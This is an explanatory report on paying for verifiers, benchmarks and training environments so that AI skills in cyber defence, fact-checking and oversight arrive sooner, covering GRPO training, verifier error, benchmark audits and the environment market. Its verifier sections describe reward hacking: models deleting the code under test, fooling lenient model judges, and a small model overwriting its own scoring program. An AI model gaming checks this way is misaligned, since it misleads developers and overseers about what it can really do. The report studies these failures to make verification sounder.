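# Paying for Verifiers and Training Environments in Cyber Defence, Epistemics and AI Oversight

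## Differential development and training by automatic checking

Differential development means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protective ones come before the dangers they address. The idea comes from research on catastrophic risk, whose early concerns included nanotechnology and engineered viruses. AI developers improve their models by setting them tasks that a computer can score, and the models tend to improve fastest where such tasks are plentiful. Someone who wants AI systems to become good at repairing insecure software or spotting false claims sooner could therefore pay for the tasks and the scoring. Whether philanthropic funders and governments should do that is still debated, and depends on whether the order of arrival matters and whether automatic checks largely determine it.

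### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in the early 2000s and returned to it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He doubted that bans would work, because somebody will probably build any technology with large commercial potential, and with the worst technologies a single breach could be fatal. But people can influence how fast each technology arrives, and sometimes the order. So he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons. He also noted that a technology that helps attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country develops it.

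Differential development may be much older than its name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg points to the Mohists of China's Warring States period, who spread knowledge of siege defence to make aggressive war impractical. He also argues that vaccines didn't have to come after long-range sea voyages, and that if they had come first, the New World would have escaped its great pandemics. On this view, the order of invention isn't fixed, even if humanity eventually invents everything it can.

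Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research policy. On one side they put risk-increasing technologies, which do harm already or could cause a catastrophe. Against these, Sandbrink and colleagues set three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg's example is the coded lock that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
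- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. Encryption that a quantum computer cannot break would count.
- Substitute technologies give much the same benefit with less danger, as solar power does for coal.

Software repair and fact-checking are defensive in this sense, since they make a society harder to harm but don't change the AI systems an attacker might use. Tools for supervising AI are closer to safety technology.

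The approach requires predicting what a technology will do and being able to speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Solar power is an encouraging precedent. Governments and companies backed it for decades while it was uncompetitive, and Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module fell by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative shipments. He expects the method to work best where the protective technology acts directly on the problem, where research funding can advance it, and where a standard technical core already exists to build on. The approach also needs only one convinced funder, even if the others are mistaken.

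He is less hopeful about general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and both good and bad. A large AI model is about as general-purpose as technology gets. A funder who wants to apply differential development to AI therefore has to aim at something narrower than the model, such as a particular skill, and hope that improving it does not improve too many others.

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought a version of the idea to a wider public in late November 2023, in an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. His "d/acc", or defensive accelerationism, favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers without giving more power to a central authority. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) wrote that the most compelling objection he had found was that if superintelligence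 is only a few years away, speeding up beneficial technologies will not be enough unless somebody also slows down harmful ones.

### Why skills with cheap checks come first

A language model first learns by predicting the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a huge body of mostly human writing. Since 2024 the leading developers have relied heavily on a further stage of training. Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* describes how the model receives a problem, writes out a chain of reasoning and arrives at an answer. Training then makes similar reasoning more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong. When an automatic check determines which answers are right, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

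Grading is the bottleneck. If people must mark every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay for, and harder problems need scarcer and more expensive markers. A computer can keep running software tests or checking formal proofs for as long as the hardware lasts. Toner thinks this is the main reason AI advanced first in mathematics and programming. She allows for others, including that code sells well and that AI companies employ many people who can write it.

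The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turns this into a general rule. Many tasks are far easier to check than to do; a sudoku takes a while to solve and a moment to verify. Others run the opposite way, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, and that the two rise in proportion. He gives five properties that make a task verifiable:

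1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The score follows the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The score ranks solutions, so that a better attempt earns more than a worse one.

Calling this a law overstates the evidence. Wei mainly argues from the fact that most benchmarks proposed for AI were easy to verify and that AI has since solved them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so his sample contains few of the cases that could have counted against him. His boldest claim, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, is even harder to test, because if AI fails at a task, anyone can reply that it was never solvable. The rule still fits the record in mathematics and code. It seems safer to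 use it to decide where to direct training effort than to predict whether AI will solve a particular new task.

Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work beforehand. This is more useful to a funder than the essay's main point, because a funder can pay for that work. Marking a competition mathematics problem takes skill, unless the marker has an answer key. Reading code for errors is tedious, but a thorough set of tests can check a new program quickly. Someone has to write the answer key or tests only once, and every check after that is easy.

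AI improves rapidly where training data are abundant and the physical world imposes few delays. In its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposed projects, the US innovation policy think tank IFP argues that a well-aimed intervention in those starting conditions could reverse the order in which offensive and defensive capabilities appear. The argument is plausible, but it is based on how AI progress works in general, and not on a measurement of any such reversal.

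Toner points out that a task can have a definite answer and still be hard to verify. Whether a certain reaction will produce a certain chemical has a definite answer, but finding it requires a laboratory experiment. A poem that must satisfy a list of formal constraints has no single right answer, yet checking it against the list is easy. Protective work has many problems like the chemical one. For example, it is hard to establish whether an intruder is inside a company's network tonight, even though the question has a definite answer.

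How far this kind of training will reach depends on where, besides mathematics and code, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and on how much gains in those areas will carry over to other tasks. Toner posed both questions in 2025.

Developers' most flexible way to grade answers is to have a second language model judge them. It can judge almost anything, but its verdicts may not match what people care about. Toner saw some encouraging signs that gains in one area would spread to others. Models trained mostly on mathematics and code had learned to notice their own mistakes and to break a problem into parts, which should help with nearly any task. But researchers had no principled way to predict how far improvement on one task would carry over to another. She guessed that developers would find automatic checks for a few more areas, a small share of what people want from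 AI, and that gains would then spread well enough for small hand-made datasets, of perhaps hundreds or thousands of examples per area, to cover the rest.

How widely training gains spread to other skills matters a great deal to potential funders. If they spread very widely, ordinary commercial training on code will deliver much of the protective skill for free, and any environment built for defenders will also make models better at attack. If they hardly spread at all, a funded environment will improve only the skill it trains, so its value will depend on which skill the funder chose. Toner's middle case is the best one for funders, since a foundation could plausibly afford to produce a few thousand good examples that a commercial developer might not bother to make.

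### A repository with a known flaw

A made-up example helps define the four things a funder could buy. An open-source program that opens image files has a flaw. If a file gives a false size for its picture, the program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the picture, and an attacker can use this to take over the computer. The program's maintainers fixed the flaw long ago, so both the faulty code and a good fix exist. An engineer puts the faulty version of the code repository on an isolated machine, removes any record of the fix, gives a model tools to read and edit the files, and asks it to remove the flaw.

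The verifier, or grader, decides whether the model has succeeded. Here it builds the edited program, feeds it a malicious image, and checks for the memory error. Then it runs the program's ordinary tests to make sure that normal images still open. Without those tests, the model could earn full marks by deleting the image reader, which would be reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task).

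The training environment consists of the isolated machine, the faulty code, the tools, the instructions and the verifier. It is a training environment because the developer uses the score to update the model. A model would learn very little from a single repository, so a useful collection needs many, with different kinds of flaws.

A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks, say three hundred, used to measure and compare models. The same repository could go into a benchmark or a training collection, but it should not go into both, because if a model has trained on the test tasks, its score will overstate its skill.

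A ground-truth dataset is a collection of cases whose correct answers are known independently of the model. In the example, it would record whether each of several thousand programs contains a flaw, which lines it is on, and which change removed it. The dataset does not run any code. It is most useful for questions that no quick test can settle, such as "is this code safe?", where replies can be graded only against a trusted record. Kim's blog essay *Rethinking Verifiability* draws a similar distinction between tasks that come with their own tests and tasks that can be checked only with privileged information, such as the true answer. Patching mostly belongs to the first group, and checking a factual claim usually belongs to the second.

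The patching task does well on Wei's properties. Programmers broadly agree on what a repair should achieve, and a developer can check many attempts at once. A pass-or-fail result does not rank two patches, but Wei notes that averaging such results over many examples gives a graded score. The task is weakest on whether the score tracks real quality. Keles observes in a blog post on verification that a mechanical check covers only the facts that somebody chose to write down, and that two people might well write different tests for the same system. The model's patch may stop this malicious image but let the next one through.

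### The question for funders

Funders and governments could pay for environments, benchmarks and ground-truth datasets of this kind so that protective skills arrive sooner than commercial demand would bring them. IFP argues in favour, on the grounds that markets undersupply public goods and nothing guarantees that defence will keep pace with attack. One objection is that the market may do the same work anyway, and another is that newer models may soon make the work irrelevant. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) takes both objections seriously while making a case for acceleration.

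The balance is likely to differ between the three areas where people most often want such help. In cyber defence (finding and repairing flaws and keeping intruders out), the argument for paying is that the AI skills behind automated attack can also be applied quickly to automated defence, as IFP believes. The argument against is that a model usually has to learn to recognise flaws in order to repair them, and attackers can use that skill too.

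Epistemics is the work of arriving at true beliefs, including forecasting, checking claims and knowing how confident to be. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* puts forecasting first among the capabilities worth encouraging, because decision-makers will need to know what is coming. A sceptic can cite Wei's essay-checking example to argue that where checking takes more work than writing, a funder could spend a lot and still not get a verifier worth training against.

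The last area is oversight, the checking of AI systems' work and conduct by people, other AI systems or both. Sandberg considers the argument from timing "very clear" here, because powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before any method of making it safe. But developers have their own reasons to supervise the models they sell, and an answer key for whether a capable model has behaved honestly is hard to obtain at any price.

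## How a check becomes a training signal, and how a faulty check spoils it

In the image-file example, the verifier passes some patches and fails others. The model learns from those results only when the developer uses them to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual method compares several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt passes. A verifier that wrongly passes one failed attempt in a hundred may do no harm or may ruin the training, depending on which failures it passes.

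### One training step

Suppose the model attempts the repair 16 times. The attempts differ because a language model chooses each word partly at random. Four patches pass and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The group's average is 0.25, and its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is about 0.43. The training software then works out an "advantage" for each attempt:

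advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Each passing patch gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing patch about −0.58. Training nudges the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If only one patch had passed, its advantage would have been +3.87, so a rare success counts for more. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, including any pointless or mistaken steps.

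Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The broader term, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions that a small program could check. A correct response earned 10 points and any other response earned none. The training used an older method, PPO, in which a second model predicts the first model's score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which takes less computing. Test scores rose on each trained skill, but the average across all the tests did not always rise.

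The method became famous when *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described training a model with GRPO and no human-written examples of reasoning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. Accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Software scored the attempts by fixed rules, comparing mathematical answers with an answer key or running programs against prepared test cases. DeepSeek-AI had considered using a second neural network to judge reasoning, but rejected it after seeing that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

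### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens if all 16 pass. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and G the number of attempts. The chance that the group contains at least one success and one failure is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If the model solves a task 2% of the time, its chance of at least one success is about 15% with 8 attempts, 28% with 16 and 73% with 64. If it solves a task half the time, 8 attempts are almost always enough.

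Developers can work around this by using more computation. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system, discards groups with uniform scores and draws more tasks until it has a full batch. Another approach is to keep attempting one task until both a success and a failure turn up. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the task's pass rate. That is 3 attempts at a 50% pass rate and about 50 at 2%.

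The pass rates that people in the industry ask for roughly match this arithmetic. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the startups that build training environments for them. Several wanted a minimum pass rate of 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task the model never passes may be impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer. One interviewee would mix tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because some that look impossible become learnable as training goes on. The same interviewee might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

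Problems that a model rarely solves can still be useful for training. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the developers' report on the Chinese model of that name, describes a second stage of training on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight but solved at least once in 512 attempts. In the developers' tests on a smaller model, this stage produced further gains after those from moderately difficult problems had levelled off. But in the mathematical model presented in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), training can make a solution more common only if the AI model already finds it sometimes, and cannot create one that it never finds.

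A funder therefore has to commission cyber defence tasks that are hard for a particular model. Tasks that suit this year's models may be too easy for next year's, so a collection with a wide range of difficulty should stay useful for longer.

### When the verifier passes a failure

A verifier's mistakes also corrupt a larger share of the rewards when the task is hard. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and the verifier passes every success but also wrongly passes 1% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, the verifier rewards all 200 successes and 98 of the 9,800 failures, so about a third of the rewards are wrong. With the same verifier, only about 1% of the rewards would be wrong if the model succeeded half the time, but 83% would be wrong if it succeeded 0.2% of the time. This is a good reason to take the hardest problems only from a pool with verified answers, as the GLM-4.5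 developers did.

Training often still works when a third of the rewards go to failures. If the wrong passes fall at random, each bad patch has a 1% chance of a reward and each good patch is certain of one, so over many groups training still favours good patches. Rad and colleagues summarise this as J, the share of correct attempts that pass minus the share of incorrect attempts that pass. In their theory, the model learns whenever J is above zero, and errors only slow it down. At zero it drifts, and below zero it gets steadily worse. Their experiments on Python programming, with artificial errors added to the scores, showed the same reversal at zero. The verifier in the example has a J of 0.99, so random errors of that size should hardly matter.

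Now suppose that all 98 wrong passes come from one trick, such as deleting the image reader in a project whose tests never open an image. The verifier's error rate is still 1%, but the trick earns full marks every time, so GRPO reinforces it just as it would a real repair. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several solutions earn the same reward, the one that was most common at the start eventually replaces the others. By that reasoning, real repairs would replace the trick at a 2% success rate, but the trick would replace real repairs at 0.2%, where it starts out about five times as common. The trick may do even better in practice, since it could work on hundreds of repositories while each flaw needs its own repair.

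Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and similarly concluded that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. The clearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Egashira and colleagues on simple reasoning tasks. With a sound verifier, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because it earned too little reward for the model to learn to use it.

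This distinction helps reconcile findings that otherwise look contradictory. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and flipped some of the scores. With up to 20% of the scores flipped, the average result stayed within one percentage point of training on clean scores, and with 30% flipped it stayed within about two. All three authors work at Handshake AI, which sells training data and environments, so they have an interest in the title's claim. They warn that their margins of error allow larger losses and that they have not found a general tolerance level. Real verifiers' mistakes are also not random. By Gupta and Joshi's account, when the same group used a small language model as the verifier, training stalled at a best score of 0.704, against 0.871 with a larger one.

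*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used a harsher test, replacing correct entries in the answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Most combinations of model and subject tolerated up to 30% wrong entries. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of the key wrong, whereas Llama models had already deteriorated with 50% wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested five refinements of the training method on data with wrong labels, and none did better than plain GRPO on the same data. It seems unwise to buy a carelessly labelled dataset in the hope that a better algorithm will make up for it.

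Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. A model might hack the reward by looking up a published solution, or by reading later versions of the repository in which the maintainers had already fixed the bug. The worst case is a model that can edit its own verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a small model learned to overwrite its scoring program and did so in 99.9% of attempts, by which point it solved only 1.2% of the tasks honestly. Reward hacking may also do damage beyond the task, since Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model showed misaligned behaviour after learning it.

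Wrongly failing a good attempt is usually less dangerous than passing a bad one, since the model can't exploit it, but it does the most harm where successes are scarce. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a verifier rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If a task has a 2% success rate, wrongly failing half the successes cuts the chance that a group of 64 attempts contains both passes and failures from 73% to about 47%.

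### Choosing a verifier

The table compares the main kinds of verifier. The entry for later outcomes is based on reasoning about how such a check works. The other entries are based on Gupta and Joshi's review and on reports from people who build environments.

| Verifier | Cost | Usual error | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Very cheap once somebody has the answers | Fails correct answers in an unexpected format | Low |
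| Software tests | Cheap to run, skilled work to write | Pass incomplete programs; strict tests fail good ones | Moderate, and high if the model can edit the tests |
| Proof checker | Cheap to run, but stating the problem formally takes expertise | Proves a statement that differs from the intended one | Low for the proof, higher for a badly written statement |
| Simulator | Expensive to build well | The copy behaves differently from the real system | Moderate, through bugs in the copy |
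| Later outcome | Cheap to record, but may take months | Luck: a sensible forecast can miss | Low, unless the model can look up or influence the outcome |
| Expert rubric (a scoring list written by specialists) | High if experts also do the marking | Leaves out something that matters | High if the list never changes |
| Model judge | Moderate, with no expert needed for each attempt | Usually too lenient | High |

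Checkers that use answer keys tend to reject correct answers rather than accept wrong ones, which is the safer error for training, but they make it often. Automatic checkers for mathematics are almost always right when they accept an answer, but they reject 7–14% of correct answers, and on general science questions they reject 42–65%. Often the cause is trivial, such as software that fails to treat "1/2" and "0.5" as equal, and is cheap to fix if somebody looks for it.

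Tests tend to err the other way, by accepting wrong answers. In a study of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of software repairs, a program searched for loopholes in the tests. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, it found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed. When a language model was used to write better tests, 61.9% of the tests it wrote rejected the correct patch. Proof checkers have a narrower weakness. Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. An audit of five proof benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

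Simulated websites and business software must convincingly copy the real thing. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain that the copies are commonly too buggy to use for training. Gupta and Joshi report that when scripts graded how well 13 leading models used such tools, the models exploited flaws at rates between 0% and 22.3%.

Model judges can be easy to fool. One judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of right ones. Some judges have approved a response that was just a single colon. In one training run against a weak judge, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" with no answer. Most of these figures come from older judges, but larger judges were not reliably safer in these tests. A panel of judges helps less than one would expect because its members tend to make the same mistakes. Nine leading models amounted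 to about two independent votes.

Hanchung Lee's *The Training Grounds* (2026), a blog post on environment design, advises using programmatic checks wherever possible and a model judge only when nothing else will do. It also recommends changing the rubric during training to make it harder to exploit. This is sensible, but much protective work outside software has no programmatic check, so funders will often be left with the expensive or gameable options in the table.

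A verifier can also get worse without anybody changing it. One verifier caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An error rate measured before training may therefore understate the verifier's error rate at the end of the run.

### What audits of well-known benchmarks found

Three benchmarks contained serious errors, even though they had received far more expert attention than most training environments do. These benchmarks measure models, but their tests and answer keys work just as verifiers do in training, so the same kinds of errors can occur in verifiers.

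SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, each with tests that a repair must pass. OpenAI created it in 2024 after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8% they checked for features that nobody had asked for.

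The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI looked only at problems that models often fail, which will turn up tests that reject good patches but mostly miss tests that accept bad ones. The search for loopholes exposed errors of the second kind, which are more dangerous to train on.

OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it later audited too.

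The best pass rate on the successor's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. The engineers and agents disagreed most about tests that let incomplete work through, which were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agents. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

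If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some broken ones. It may have done so by guessing what the hidden tests required, remembering the original fix or benefiting from a lenient test, none of which is the skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

Answer keys can contain many errors even in mathematics, where checking should be easier because each problem has one answer. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338 in the revised version (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*,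 2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. Wrong answers in the key had probably been hiding some of that ability, though newer models may account for part of the increase.

AI helped find the faults in both SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, and OpenAI notes that checks this thorough were costly or impractical until recently. Paying to audit the verifiers developers already use could be a cheaper way to improve training than commissioning new ones, particularly if auditors look for bad work that passes as well as good work that fails.

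## Why commercial demand may leave protective tasks short

Most training environments exist because an AI developer agreed to pay for them, so a few companies' budgets largely determine which skills models practise. Economic theory gives good reasons to expect these companies to buy too few protective tasks. But vendors already sell very many security environments, and investors are putting tens of millions of dollars into defensive AI. The shortage is probably small for the kinds of protection that wealthy customers buy and larger for the rest.

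### Who builds and who buys

The market has many sellers and few buyers. In Barber and Denain's account, specialist startups build almost nothing but environments. Data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing used to sell mainly human labelling but now sell environments too, and they can staff a large project faster than a developer could hire for it. AI developers also build their own environments, which avoids paying a vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities private. Software companies probably help with some of the tasks set inside their own products.

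The main buyers are the leading AI developers. According to Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), a venture capital firm's market analysis, only they have both the urgency and the budget to pay for training infrastructure this early. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 environment startups. Almost all had fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Anthropic worked with more than a dozen vendors and was often a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall. They believe OpenAI bought from fewer vendors but spent more on data overall.

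Mathematics and code are still the most common subjects. Kourabi and Patel believe demand for code is so strong that some defunct startups have been bought only for their private code repositories. Demand for mathematics may be shrinking. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make, but that training on them carries over less well to other skills.

The fastest growth is in enterprise workflows, meaning routine office work such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Another founder expected this area to explode because AI developers look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. A business can easily work out what it would save if software filed its expense reports, but it's much harder to work out what it saved by preventing a break-in.

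### What a task costs

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to several of Barber and Denain's interviewees, and a few complex software tasks reach $20,000. The simulated software around the tasks costs extra. A copy of a website costs about $20,000 and a good copy of a product like Slack around $300,000, though one copy may support hundreds of tasks. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

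Training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds software engineering tasks, of about $2,400 in computing per task. A developer would spend this much by making 64 attempts at a task on each of five occasions, at $7.50 per attempt (500,000 tokens, or word fragments, at $15 per million). At $1 per attempt, the total would be $320.

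*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025), written for Mechanize, describes a choice between a few carefully made tasks and a much larger number of cheap ones that models learn less from. Mechanize would benefit if developers bought more expensive tasks, so it has an interest in a high estimate of how much compute cheap ones waste.

Computing costs also limit what a funder can achieve by giving tasks away. If Mechanize's estimate is about right, a developer spends $2,900 to buy a $500 task and train on it, so getting the task free saves only about a sixth of the total. Developers may not use free protective tasks unless they already want the skill being trained.

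### How large the market has become

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In January 2026, Wing VC estimated that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $90 million would bring it to only $450 million. The two figures may not conflict, since the $1 billion was a plan and may have covered work that Wing VC left out.

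Wing VC has a financial stake in this industry because it backed Bespoke Labs, which builds environments (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). But an investor has more reason to overstate demand than to understate it, so the lower figure deserves some weight.

Vendors' sales have been growing quickly. The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that Fleet, which sells copies of popular business software, had gone from $1 million in annualised revenue late the previous year to more than $60 million. Halluminate builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, said that annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures and that four of the top five closed-model developers in the United States were customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). If both reports are right, these two small companies together sell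 roughly $100 million of environments a year, though each figure is extrapolated from one quarter's sales.

The larger data companies are moving the same way. Scale AI reported in *RL Environments* that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve environments. In July 2026, Mercor agreed to buy the environment startup Deeptune. Mercor's annualised gross revenue was $2 billion in June, double its level earlier in the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. CNA (2026) reported in *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* that Mercor raised another $750 million in November. Mercor mainly supplies human experts, so its revenue greatly overstates the market for environments.

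These later reports give revenues and valuations but no price per task, and the $200 to $2,000 range may be out of date. Wu estimates that Halluminate's environments must roughly double in complexity every six to eight months to stay useful. Over two years that would make them eight to sixteen times as complex, which should push prices up unless AI makes environments much cheaper to build. Even so, environments are a small part of the cost of AI. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research computing at around $19 billion.

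### Why protection may go unbought

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) applies the standard economic argument about public goods to AI safety. A public good, such as a stable climate, is something that people can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from using. A company that makes its AI safer bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, and each company can hope to gain from what others spend. Suppose that a set of patching tasks costs $1 million to build, would bring an AI developer $600,000 in extra sales, and would save users of open-source software $10 million. The developer won't order the tasks because they cost more than they would bring in, even though their total benefit is far greater than their cost.

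A training environment is what economists call a club good rather than a public good, because training on it doesn't use it up but its owner can restrict access. A market can therefore sell environments. But buyers won't pay for the part of the benefit that goes to strangers, and the size of that part varies a lot. A bank that buys better intrusion detection keeps much of the benefit, whereas a repair to a free image reader helps everyone who opens pictures with it. Free-riding also doesn't always stop the largest players from paying. Blomquist and colleagues note that a state may gain so much from a public good that it will pay for it regardless of what others contribute.

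The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that competitive markets invest too little in invention, because the work is risky and inventors rarely capture its full value. He also noted that information is hard to sell, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Vendors of training tasks face a milder version of this problem, since a developer can learn from a sample how to make its own tasks.

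Security has a further problem, which Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore described in a 2006 survey of its economics. Buyers can't easily tell secure software from insecure software, so they won't pay extra for security, and sellers have little reason to provide it. Anderson and Moore also observed that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer the losses. A company comparing two AI coding assistants can soon see which one finishes more work, but the flaws that each leaves behind may take years to surface, and may then hurt the company's customers more than the company. A developer that wants to win the comparison will therefore buy tasks that reward working features before tasks that reward secure ones.

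Some protective tasks have no obvious customer. IFP gives the example of AI that automatically repeats scientific studies to check their results. Researchers, patients and governments would all benefit, but it isn't clear who would pay for it. Vendors also have to earn their money back quickly. The blogger andersonbcdefg warns prospective founders of environment companies that an environment's value falls towards zero once models have learned the skill, since models can then produce cheap training data themselves. A startup in that position will build what customers want this quarter, even if a different task would be more useful in two years.

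Secrecy makes the shortage harder to see and probably worse. Most of the vendors that Kourabi and Patel describe keep their environments closed and supply them under exclusive contracts. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. A vendor would need more than four or five non-exclusive buyers to earn more than that, and most startups have at most three. Exclusivity therefore makes sense for the vendor, but rival developers end up paying separately for similar work, and outsiders can't check the verifiers or notice which subjects are missing.

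Buyers care about secrecy too. After Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, several other developers largely stopped using it so that Meta wouldn't learn what data they wanted. The main exception is Prime Intellect, which publishes its environments and runs a hub where others can do the same.

Governments and victims of cyberattacks hold some of the best data for checking answers. IFP points out that agencies and universities have scientific datasets that AI developers can't use, sometimes because of old regulations or because nobody could easily make money from the data. For intrusion detection, the ideal dataset would include records from companies that suffered break-ins and later worked out what the intruder did. A company that shares these records risks lawsuits and embarrassment, and most of the benefit would go to others.

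Vendors buy private data when its owner is willing to sell. On its Y Combinator page, the startup idler invites companies with 10 to 100 employees to license their code or anonymised business records. But a higher price may not be enough to obtain records of a break-in, and a funder may also need a government's legal powers.

### Where protection already has customers

Cyber defence fits the theory least well. Bugcrowd (2026), which organises outside researchers to look for security flaws, announced a product with hundreds of thousands of environments in which models find, exploit and repair real flaws in open-source software. The company said that leading model developers were already using it, but didn't name them. If "hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000, another 1,000 repair tasks funded by a foundation would equal at most 0.5% of this one vendor's stock. Those tasks might still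 be worth having if they were better made or covered flaws that Bugcrowd's collection misses, but more tasks of the same kind would be hard to justify.

Detecting intruders looked more neglected until recently. Forlini (2026) reported in *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures* on a startup that trains models for defensive work. Its chief executive, Alon Pluda, said that the skills popular models are trained in, such as writing code and finding bugs, apply directly to attack, whereas defence mostly means searching logs and behaving consistently over thousands of actions. Pluda was selling a product, but his account fits a market in which developers mainly buy coding tasks.

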